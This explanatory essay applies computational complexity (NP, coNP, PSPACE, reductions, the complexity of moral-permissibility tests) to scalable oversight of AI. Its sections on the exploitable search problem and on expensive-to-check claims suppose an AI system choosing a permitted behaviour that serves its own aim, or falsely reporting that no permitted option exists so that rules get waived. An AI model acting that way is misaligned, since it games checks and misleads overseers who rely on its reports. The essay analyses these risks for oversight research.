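# Checking versus finding permitted behaviour: computational complexity and AI oversight

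## Checking a behaviour and finding one

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. One of its oldest themes is that checking a proposed answer can take far less computation than finding one. Filling in a sudoku grid might take an evening, for example, while confirming that every row, column and box is right takes a minute. Researchers in AI safety hope to use this difference for *scalable oversight*, which means methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors could not do or fully check unaided. A supervisor who can easily check whether a proposed behaviour is allowed might not need to be good at finding such behaviours.

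### Sixty actions and 150 rules

Suppose an AI system may perform any of 60 actions, subject to 150 rules. Each rule names two actions and forbids the system from doing both. The goal is to complete at least 20 actions.

Suppose the system proposes a list. The overseer checks, for each rule, whether both of the named actions are on the list, and then counts the actions on the list. This takes at most 150 look-ups and one count, perhaps a quarter of an hour by hand.

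Now suppose the overseer has to find the list instead. There are about 4.19 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 actions from 60. Longer lists need no separate search, since any longer permitted list contains a permitted list of 20. A computer that tests a billion lists per second would take about seven weeks to test them all.

Whether a search has to go through every list depends on the rules. If the 150 forbidden pairs were random, about one in every 56 million lists of 20 actions would pass on average, or some 75 million lists in total, and blind guessing would find one in a fraction of a second. But the rules could also split the 60 actions into ten groups of six and forbid every pair within a group, which takes exactly 150 rules. A permitted list could then contain at most one action from each group, so at most ten actions, and a blind search for a list of 20 would take the full seven weeks and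 find nothing. Complexity theorists mostly reason about the *worst case*, meaning the hardest instances of a given size.

Sixty actions are also too few to show how hard the search becomes. A program that abandons a half-built list as soon as it breaks a rule gets through an example of this size quickly. Suppose everything is doubled, to 120 actions, 300 rules and a target of 40. The check now takes 300 look-ups, but there are about 1.15 × 10³² candidate lists, and the same computer would need some 3.6 quadrillion years to test them. Cleverer programs can handle larger problems, but nobody has found one for which the search never becomes hopeless. The *gap* is this difference, as the problem grows, between the computing time needed to find a list and the time needed to check one.

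### Four questions

It is easy to slide between four questions about such a system, and they have very different costs.

1. Is this behaviour permitted?
2. Does a permitted behaviour that meets the goal exist?
3. Which one is it?
4. Is everything this system would do permitted?

Some notation keeps them apart. Write x for the situation and y for the behaviour. In the example, x holds the 60 actions, the 150 rules and the target of 20, and y is a list of actions. The permission rule, permitted(x, y), tests whether a behaviour is allowed, whatever it achieves. The goal test, goal(x, y), tests whether it achieves what the overseer asked for. The task as a whole is the relation

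R(x, y) = permitted(x, y) and goal(x, y).

Checking means deciding whether R(x, y) holds for a given x and a given y. Deciding whether a behaviour is permitted is the part of checking that ignores the goal. The existence question is whether R(x, y) holds for some y, given x. Finding means producing such a y or correctly reporting that there is none. The question about the whole system is whether permitted(x, S(x)) holds for every situation x that the system could meet, where S(x) is what the system does in x.

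Both halves of R are necessary. The empty list breaks no rule, so a system that never does anything passes every permission test, and only the goal test can rule it out.

In the running example, we could find a permitted list using a machine that only answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one exists. We first ask whether there is a permitted list of 20 actions. If there is, we strike out the first action and ask again. If the answer is still "yes", we leave that action out. If it is now "no", we put the action back, because every remaining solution contains it. Repeating this for each of the 60 actions leaves exactly 20, which form a permitted list, and takes 61 questions in total. This method does not work for every problem. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser showed in 1994, under standard assumptions, that for some problems finding a solution is harder than learning that one exists.

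Checking everything a system might do is a different problem from checking one list of actions in one situation. A single check takes 150 look-ups, but 60 actions make 1,770 pairs, and there are more than 10²²⁰ ways to choose 150 forbidden pairs from them. Nobody can check that many situations one by one, so checking the whole system requires a different method.

### Growth and the complexity classes

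Theorists sort problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input size n. Growth is *polynomial* if the number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n. In the example, n actions make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and there cannot be more distinct rules than pairs, so the check never takes more than about n²/2 look-ups. Growth is *exponential* if each fixed addition to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. The number of possible lists of any length is 2ⁿ, which doubles with each added action. Some growth rates are faster than every polynomial but slower than exponential.

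*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The problem "Is this list permitted?" is in P. Theorists often treat "in P" as meaning "easy", but this is only roughly right, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time and is still too slow to be practical.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check quickly. A *certificate*, or witness, is extra information that makes a true claim cheap to check. Put exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a relation R, which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, such that the answer for x is "yes" precisely when some y, at most polynomially longer than x, satisfies R(x, y). "Does a permitted list of 20 exist?" fits this definition directly, and the certificate is the list. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial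 time", after an imaginary machine that guesses the right certificate and then checks it. (They do not stand for "non-polynomial", a common misreading.)

*coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Does every list of 20 actions break some rule?" is in coNP, because a single permitted list proves that the answer is "no". If the rules happen to fall into ten groups of six, pointing out the groups proves a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every set of rules. A system that claims to have found a permitted list can therefore show it to an overseer, but a system that claims no such list exists may have no proof that the overseer could confirm with 150 look-ups.

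*PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Many questions about who wins a game belong to this class. The example becomes such a game if two players take turns picking an action, neither may repeat an action or pick one that conflicts with an earlier pick, and whoever cannot move loses. A computer can determine whether the first player can force a win by exploring every line of play, one at a time. The number of lines is enormous, but the computer only needs to store the current one, which has at most 60 moves.

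A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The running example can be translated into this form by treating the two actions in each of the 1,620 pairs that no rule forbids as friends. A permitted list of 20 actions is then a group of 20 mutual friends, so any fast method for finding groups of friends would also find permitted lists. According to the post, no known method for the Facebook task is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

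A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, found the first natural problems that are complete for NP. Cook's was satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true and false makes a logical formula true. Theorists have since found thousands more. The existence question in the running example is also NP-complete if the number of actions can grow, though showing this takes a proof. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and for every finding task whose solutions are short and quick to check, so restricting NP to yes-or-no questions loses less than it seems to. The game with alternating picks is complete for PSPACE.

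A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly, however much time and memory it has. The running example is decidable because it has finitely many lists, so a computer with enough time could test them all. The problem becomes undecidable if the behaviour can be any computer program and the rule is that it must never perform action 17. If we add action 17 as the last step of a program that does not already contain it, the new program performs action 17 exactly when the original finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

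### What is proved and what is only believed

P lies inside both NP and coNP, because an algorithm that can answer the question by itself can ignore the certificate. NP and coNP both lie inside PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats one.

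P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P, so at least one of the last three classes is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP are unproven beliefs, and nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE. In Gasarch's polls of researchers, the share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2001 to 88% in 2018. The main argument for it is that people have spent decades looking for a fast algorithm for any of thousands of NP-complete problems and have found none.

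A stronger belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, has recently been refuted. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that satisfiability needs fully exponential time, 2 to the power cn for some constant c above zero, even for formulas built from clauses of three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this, and Anthropic released its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where n is the number of variables. That outgrows every polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. The algorithm is also still very slow. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a formula with a million variables is about 97% of n. Impagliazzo, who is helping to organise an independent review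 of the claims, said in an interview for AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that almost nobody would feel immediate consequences. Finding can no longer be said to need exponential time in the strict sense, but it is still believed to need more than polynomial time.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that provides evidence in the other direction. They proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns the number of additions and multiplications a formula requires. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the statement through the permanent, a sum of products over the entries of an n × n table. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes more operations than any polynomial in n allows. This does not settle P versus NP either. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that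 his confidence in P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis fell, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%.

Theorists disagree more about when a proof might arrive. A day after giving those odds, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. On 3 December, Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

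The uncertainty about P versus NP matters less to an overseer than to a theorist. Oversight needs a quick check, and this one takes 150 look-ups whether or not P equals NP. The overseer wants a powerful AI system because finding the list is hard. If somebody discovered a practical fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, the overseer could find the list without help.

### What the overseer pays for

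In the running example, the system finds a list by whatever method it has, and the overseer only checks it. The overseer does not have to understand how the system found the list or trust its motives, since a list containing a forbidden pair fails the check no matter who wrote it. Even if the system becomes a thousand times better at finding lists, the check requires no more look-ups.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight in similar terms. One framing in AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful, untrusted prover. The practical setting is training, where developers shape an AI system by rewarding what it does, so they need to reward the right behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge it. AISI wants to use complexity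 theory to establish when such arrangements work, when they provably cannot, and how large their errors can get.

The same agenda describes what AISI calls the exploitable search problem, which already arises in the running example. R is a relation, so one situation can have many acceptable behaviours. With randomly drawn rules, about 75 million lists of 20 were permitted, and the system picks which of them the overseer sees. If the rules leave out something that matters, a system with its own aim can choose a permitted list that serves that aim and pass the check every time.

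Mathematicians were recently in the overseer's position. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had developed it with the company's AI model Claude, which he says often outpaced him. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, and members of the Lean community certified it within a day. They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which corresponds to the goal test, and that the proof was valid, which corresponds to the permission rule. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. Impagliazzo told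 AFP that he saw research as a whole moving this way, with AI doing most of the solving and people verifying and explaining, at least "until next year".

A Lean proof and a list of paired actions are both easy to check, because the rules are complete and written down, and whether a proposal obeys them depends only on the proposal. An overseer who wants to know whether a plan will hurt anyone has to look beyond the text of the plan, and how hard the check is then depends on what "permitted" means.

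## Why finding can cost exponentially more than checking

Each of the two demands on the list of actions is easy to meet by itself. The empty list passes the permission rule, and a list of all 60 actions passes the goal test. Meeting both at once is hard because each action we add rules out every action that conflicts with it, so a poor early choice can leave no permitted action to add long before the list reaches 20.

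Computer scientists call the combined problem *Independent Set*. They draw a graph with a point for each action and a line for each rule, then look for k points with no line between any two of them. Mount's university lecture notes, *NP-Completeness* (2025), give the example of a host who wants to invite as many friends as possible to a party, but some pairs do not get along.

### A logic puzzle disguised as a list of actions

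Independent Set is in NP because a list is its own certificate. We show that it is also NP-complete by translating another NP-complete problem into rules about actions.

That other problem is *3-SAT*, a version of satisfiability. Its formulas consist of clauses, and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. A setting of the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true.

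Mount sketches Cook's argument that satisfiability is hard because a formula can describe a check. Every problem in NP has a program that checks a certificate y for a situation x in polynomial time. A computer runs that program on circuits of logic gates, and a formula of polynomial length can describe everything those circuits do. If we fix x and leave the bits of y as variables, some setting satisfies the formula exactly when some certificate passes the check. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore find certificates quickly for every problem in NP.

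The translation from 3-SAT to lists of actions has four steps.

1. For each clause, create three actions, one for each literal.
2. Forbid every pair of actions that come from the same clause.
3. Forbid every pair in which one action stands for a variable and the other for its negation.
4. Set the target to the number of clauses.

The formula (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c) produces nine actions and a target of three. Step 2 adds nine rules and step 3 adds six. Setting a to false and b and c to true satisfies the formula. Picking "b" from the first clause and "not a" from each of the others gives three actions that break no rule.

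This works for every formula. If some setting satisfies the formula, we pick one true literal from each clause. No two picks contradict each other, because the same setting makes them all true, so they form a permitted list that reaches the target. Conversely, a permitted list that reaches the target must contain exactly one action from each clause, since step 2 allows at most one. Step 3 ensures that the chosen literals never contradict each other, so we can make them all true, which satisfies every clause. Any variable not on the list can take either value.

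Mount stresses that the translation doesn't involve solving the formula. It treats every literal the same way, so it runs in polynomial time even when nobody knows whether a solution exists.

A formula with 20 clauses and ten variables produces the running example exactly if each variable appears three times plain and three times negated, and never twice in one clause. This gives 60 actions, 60 rules from step 2, 90 rules from step 3 and a target of 20. Ten variables have only 1,024 settings, so a computer could solve this instance almost instantly by going back to the formula. Longer formulas can encode much harder problems. Because a program can check a multiplication quickly, a large enough set of rules could encode the problem of finding the two primes whose product is a given 600-digit number. Anyone with a fast method for finding permitted lists could therefore break the codes that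 rely on factoring being hard.

### From yes-or-no answers to a list

The complexity classes P and NP contain yes-or-no problems, but an overseer wants the list. The corresponding class for finding, *FNP*, uses the same relations R(x, y) as the definition of NP, but the task is to return some y that satisfies R(x, y), or to report correctly that none exists.

In the running example, striking out one action at a time takes 60 yes-or-no answers once we know that a permitted list exists. In the nine-action example, we strike out "a" and then "b" from the first clause, because a permitted list of three still exists without them. We keep "c", because striking it out would leave nothing from that clause. In the second clause we strike out "not a" but keep "b", because the only alternative left is "not c", which conflicts with the "c" we kept. In the third clause only "c" remains. The result is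 "c", "b" and "c", so the formula is satisfied when b and c are true.

The method works because striking out an action leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, which the same source of answers can handle. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, the memo behind their 1994 article, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) note that some version of the method works for every NP-complete problem, whichever kind of certificate we want. It can fail for other problems. For example, computers can quickly tell that a 600-digit number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Bellare and Goldwasser also give a counterexample for which every kind of certificate is harder to find than the yes-or-no answer, assuming that guessing adds power to computations that run for double-exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

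For an NP-complete task, a system that can always say correctly whether a permitted list exists can also produce one, if it exists, with polynomially more work. An overseer therefore never has to accept a bare "yes", because it can ask for the list and check it. If the "yes" was wrong, the list will fail the check. The overseer can't catch a wrong "no" this way, because there is no list to check.

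### How many steps the search really takes

Branching is a much less wasteful way to search than the seven-week test of every list of 20. At each step, we choose an action that appears in at least three rules. If the list leaves it out, n − 1 actions remain to be decided. If the list includes it, we can also remove the actions it conflicts with, so at most n − 4 remain. The number of cases C(n) is therefore at most C(n − 1) + C(n − 4), which grows like 1.38ⁿ. Once no action appears in more than two rules, the remaining actions form chains and rings, which a computer can solve directly.

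Researchers have spent decades lowering that base. Robert Tarjan and Anthony Trojanowski reached about 1.26ⁿ in 1977, and Xiao and Nagamochi (2013), in *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Independent Set*, reached 1.1996ⁿ. Their algorithm simplifies the problem before it branches. Suppose u and v conflict, and everything else that conflicts with u also conflicts with v. The algorithm can then discard v, because u could replace v in any permitted list. Xiao and Nagamochi also measure progress more finely by giving each action a weight that depends on how many rules mention it. Removing an action lowers the weights of the actions it conflicted with, which also counts as progress.

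*A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues, 2025) still gives 1.19951ⁿ as the best general bound. The problem is to remove the fewest actions so that no forbidden pair remains, which leaves a longest permitted list. The paper also gives better bounds when each action appears in only a few rules. The table applies these bounds to 60 and 600 actions, leaving out a polynomial factor.

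| Most rules that mention any one action | Growth | Steps for 60 actions | Steps for 600 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07625ⁿ | 80 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 1.13735ⁿ | 2,300 | 3.4 × 10³³ |
| 5 | 1.17354ⁿ | 15,000 | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| No limit | 1.19951ⁿ | 55,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ |

So 60 actions are easy, and the case with 120 actions needs only about three billion steps, while a blind search would take 3.6 quadrillion years. With 600 actions and 1,500 rules, checking takes 1,500 look-ups and a count, but the search is guaranteed to finish only within 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ steps, which would take about 8 × 10³⁰ years at a billion steps per second. The problem remains NP-complete even if no action appears in more than three rules.

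The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 means that these growth rates cannot be the best possible for very large n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had shown years earlier that if 3-SAT has an algorithm that beats every exponential rate, so does Independent Set. The refutation makes no difference at 600 actions. With the constant and the logarithms taken as before, OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of about 633 for a formula with 600 variables, so it is slower than trying all 2⁶⁰⁰ settings.

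### Claims that are expensive to check

A permitted list of 20 proves that 20 is possible, but not that 21 is impossible. *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026), a combinatorics paper, shows as part of its argument that a graph of 186 points has an independent set of 18 points but none of 19. A program found the set of 18, and a reader can confirm it by looking up 153 pairs. Another program ruled out 19 by searching about 27 million cases. A reader who doubts that result has to repeat the search or find another proof.

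If every true claim that no permitted list reaches the target had a short certificate, meaning a short proof that an algorithm could check quickly, then NP would equal coNP. The translation from 3-SAT turns a formula that no setting satisfies into a set of rules that no list of the required length obeys. Every problem in coNP reduces to recognising such formulas, so every problem in coNP would also have short certificates. NP and coNP are widely believed to differ. This belief is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make the two classes equal, but they might be equal even if P ≠ NP.

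Groups of conflicting actions sometimes give a short proof, as the ten groups of six did. In the version of the running example built from a formula, the 20 groups of three show that no permitted list is longer than 20 actions. But if the longest permitted list in such an example has 19 actions, the groups still only rule out lists longer than 20, and ruling out a list of exactly 20 may take a long search.

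The claim "this is the best permitted behaviour" has the same problem, since it includes the claim that nothing better exists. An overseer can avoid needing it by asking for, for example, at least 20 actions instead of as many as possible. The claim "there was no permitted way" is harder to avoid. Suppose a system reports that no permitted list reaches 20 and asks the overseer to waive three rules. The system may be right, it may have searched badly, or it may be making the claim to get those rules removed, and the overseer has no quick general test to tell these cases apart.

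### Worst cases and typical cases

P ≠ NP would guarantee only that every fast algorithm fails on some instances. For the graph of 186 points, the general bound allows about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, but the program needed only 27 million. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, warned that NP-completeness can be a poor guide to how hard the instances that come up in practice are. One NP-complete problem may be easy on most of those instances while another is hard.

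Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might be living in, using the story of the schoolteacher who told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In his version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, seeks revenge by setting problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so the solutions have to be easy to check.

In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it holds. Gauss can turn any method for checking a solution into a method for finding one, so Grouse cannot stump him. An overseer in this world could find the list without an AI system, and could also check claims of impossibility and optimality. In Impagliazzo's example of chip design, a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would first give a quick test of whether a circuit always computes the right function, and designers could then use that test to search for the smallest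 correct circuit. All this assumes that the algorithm is fast in practice as well as polynomial, and somebody would still have to write the right rules. But every code would be breakable, so nobody could rely on passwords or digital signatures to establish which person or machine had sent a message.

*Heuristica* is a world where hard instances exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to think of a problem that takes Gauss more than a day. An overseer could usually find a permitted list without help, but relying on a claim that a list is optimal would still be risky. A test that works on most circuits may still fail on the smallest ones, which are the ones a chip designer cares about. It may also fail on a strong optimiser's outputs, since they may be far from typical.

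The other three worlds differ in whether they contain *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but every efficient randomised algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). A chance is negligible if, as x gets longer, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the length of x. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

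Impagliazzo calls *Pessiland* the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily generate problems that are hard for Gauss, but he cannot generate hard problems together with their solutions. In *Minicrypt* one-way functions exist, so Grouse can pick x, compute f(x) for a one-way function f, and ask Gauss for any input that gives the same result. An overseer could use the same method to test a system's claims of impossibility, by giving it a hard problem with a planted solution and seeing whether it reports that none exists. *Cryptomania* adds public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel. In 1995 Impagliazzo thought this world was the closest to ours, although he considered the evidence fragile.

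Finding is hard on typical instances of at least one problem in NP only if we live in one of the last three worlds. Even a proof that one-way functions exist would not show that scheduling, programming or any other particular job for an AI system is among the hard problems.

### Gaps that do not depend on P ≠ NP

In some settings researchers can prove a gap outright. Suppose the only way to learn about the permission rule is to submit a whole behaviour and receive a "yes" or "no". Theorists call the source of these answers an *oracle*, and they often use one to stand for human judgement. A single query checks a proposed behaviour. But if exactly one of N possible behaviours passes, and each is equally likely to be the one, any search has at most a q/N chance of finding it within q queries, and needs about N/2 queries on average. When 60 bits describe a behaviour, N is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and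 each further bit doubles it. A quantum computer needs only about √N queries, but theorists have proved that it cannot do substantially better, so the gap stays exponential.

In this setting, there is provably no short certificate for the claim that no behaviour passes, because an overseer who has left even one behaviour untested cannot rule out that it would pass.

None of this proves P ≠ NP, because an algorithm for the running example can read the rules, which cuts the search from 4.19 × 10¹⁵ lists to around 55,000 steps. The query argument fits best when a person can recognise an acceptable plan but cannot write down the test. Even then, a system that has learned to predict the person's answers can use those predictions to guide its search, which may make the search much shorter.

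Matrix multiplication has a smaller gap between finding and checking, but one that is useful in practice. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications of numbers. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a system's claim that the product is C without computing the product. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications.

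A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere. With every other entry of r held fixed, changing the one that multiplies this nonzero entry from 0 to 1 changes the corresponding entry of (AB − C)r, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero and hide the error. A wrong product therefore passes a single trial with probability at most 1/2. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the top row of AB − C is (1, −1) and the bottom row is zero. The column (1, 1) misses the error because the two entries cancel, while (1, 0) catches it.

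Twenty independent trials reduce the chance of missing an error below one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. But *Maverick* (2026), which describes a scheme for verifying language-model computations, notes that the test saves no work when B is a single column, since computing the answer directly takes only about n² steps.

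The gap also depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains recent OpenAI preprints that lower the upper bound on the exponent to 2.25, from a best published bound of 2.371177. At n = 10,000, n^2.25 is only 10 times n², ignoring constants. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), many researchers had conjectured that the exponent is 2, which would nearly eliminate the gap. Chen cites another OpenAI preprint for a matching lower bound of 2.25, which, if correct, proves that a small gap remains.

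Chen also claims that an error-free check needs the same exponent as multiplication, at least in exact arithmetic on real numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) had left open whether a faster error-free check was possible. Generative AI developed the core of Chen's proof, and Chen invites others to verify it. If the proof is correct, a check can have a lower exponent than multiplication only by accepting a small chance of error.

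## How the meaning of "permitted" sets the cost of the check

The overseer can check whether a list follows a "not both" rule by looking at the list alone. But whether a plan harms someone depends on what happens after the system carries it out, and whether it was the best plan available depends on plans that nobody proposed.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns six ethical principles for judging whether a plan is permitted into exact tests, and proves how hard each test is to compute. The easiest takes one pass through the plan. The two hardest are as hard as planning itself, even when the proposed plan contains a single action or none at all.

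### A planning model with moral values

Lindner and colleagues start from a standard model of planning, in which the world consists of variables, each with a finite set of values. A *fact* gives one variable a value, such as "the lever is on the left", and a *state* gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition, which determines when it is possible, and effects, which may depend on the state. Some events, such as a tram moving along a track, happen by themselves at set times. A plan is a sequence of the agent's actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which all the goal facts hold.

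They then give each of the agent's actions and each fact a numerical value u, which is negative if it is morally bad and positive if it is good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's value doesn't have to match the values of its effects, so someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself can give it a negative value even when it does good.

Several of the principles depend on what would have happened if the agent had omitted an action. To work this out, Lindner and colleagues replace that action with doing nothing and run the rest of the plan again. If the omission makes a later action impossible, they skip that action too.

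Their test cases are two versions of the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. In the classical version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the tram's path. The goal in both is that the five survive. Their survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. The act of pulling the lever is worth 0, and the act of pushing the man is worth −1.

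### Six principles and their verdicts

Under each of the six definitions, whether a given plan is permitted depends on its actions, its final state, or how that state compares with other possible outcomes.

- *Deontology* considers only the acts. A plan is permissible if u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in it.
- *Utilitarianism* requires the best result. A plan is permissible if no state that the agent could have reached has a higher value than the plan's final state.
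- *Do no harm* forbids causing harm. Every bad fact that holds at the end must still hold at the end if the agent leaves out any subset of the plan's actions.
- The *Asimovian* principle, based on the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, also forbids standing by. For every bad fact that holds at the end, there must be no other plan that would have prevented it.
- *Do no instrumental harm* allows harm as a side effect. No bad fact that holds at the end may be a means to a goal fact. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave that goal unmet.
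- *Double effect* combines five conditions. The plan passes the deontological test, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, the plan does no instrumental harm, and the final state has a value above zero.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of judging a given plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible | Linear time |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
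| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | coNP-complete |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | coNP-complete |

Pulling the lever and pushing the man both end in a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing ends in one worth 1 − 5 = −4. Utilitarianism therefore permits both acts and forbids doing nothing. The principles about instrumental harm permit pulling the lever but forbid pushing the man, which matches many people's intuitions. If we delete the death of the man on the side track, the five still survive, but if we delete the death of the man from the bridge, the tram runs on and kills them.

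The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, but doing nothing fails the goal test here, so no behaviour passes both tests. The Asimovian principle forbids even doing nothing, because the bystander could have saved the five. An overseer who adopted this principle would have to reject everything the system could do.

### What each check has to look at

The overseer applies the deontological test by looking up the value of each action in the plan, so a plan of 60 actions takes 60 look-ups. The test takes little computation because whoever built the model has already decided which acts are wrong, but many of the rules that people care about are unwritten.

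The utilitarian test compares the plan with everything else the agent could have achieved. Lindner and colleagues prove how hard this is by embedding an arbitrary planning problem in the comparison. They add two facts worth 1 each and give everything else the value 0. One new action can make the first fact true at any time, and another can make the second true only in a state that meets the original problem's goal. The proposed plan performs only the first action, so it scores 1. A score of 2 is possible if and only if the original problem has a solution, so the proposed plan is permissible exactly when there is no solution. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

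The Asimovian test is just as hard when the proposal is to do nothing. Suppose a goal is not yet met, and the only harm is that it stays unmet. Doing nothing is then permissible exactly when no plan could achieve the goal.

For the do-no-harm principle, the overseer has to consider what would have happened without each subset of the plan's actions. A plan of 60 actions has 2⁶⁰ subsets. The proof that this check is coNP-complete uses 3-SAT. A harm exists at the start. The plan sets every variable to true, marks each clause that contains a true literal, removes the harm if every clause has a mark, and finally brings the harm back. Leaving out one of the first steps makes that variable false, and leaving out the last step stops the harm from returning. Some part of the plan therefore avoids the harm exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. (In the printed proof, the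 step that should remove the harm causes it instead. This is presumably a misprint, since no part of the plan could then avoid the harm.)

Lindner and colleagues give two small examples that show why the check has to test every subset of actions rather than use a simpler test, such as leaving out one action at a time. In the first, a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting either source of light leaves the object visible, so we have to delete both to see that lighting the room was a means to the goal. In the second, the plan presses a switch twice, and each press turns the light on or off. Deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, so we have to delete only one to see the effect.

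The difference between coNP and PSPACE comes from how long a counterexample can be. If a plan fails the do-no-harm test, the counterexample is a part of that plan, so it can't be longer than the plan. Once someone finds it, the overseer can verify it by rerunning the shortened plan and seeing that the harm disappears. A counterexample to a utilitarian claim may be any sequence of actions, and the shortest one may be exponentially long. If the overseer compared the plan only with alternatives up to some polynomial length, the utilitarian check would also be in coNP.

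Rules about consequences can also take little computation to check. The last condition of double effect concerns the final state, and the overseer can test it by simulating the plan and adding up the values. Principles take more computation when they compare the outcome with what other plans, or altered versions of this one, would have led to. All this assumes that the model predicts every effect correctly. An overseer who has to work out an action's effects in the real world has a further problem, even with the simplest rule about outcomes.

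### Why other analyses disagree

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) ranks ethical theories differently. For each theory, it defines a condition that an action has to satisfy and analyses the time needed to meet it. Hedonism's condition takes the least time, while consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes.

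Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that Reynolds found that deontology and utilitarianism both need exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the 2020 journal version of Lindner and colleagues' work, where deontology takes linear time, whether it judges acts or goals, and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

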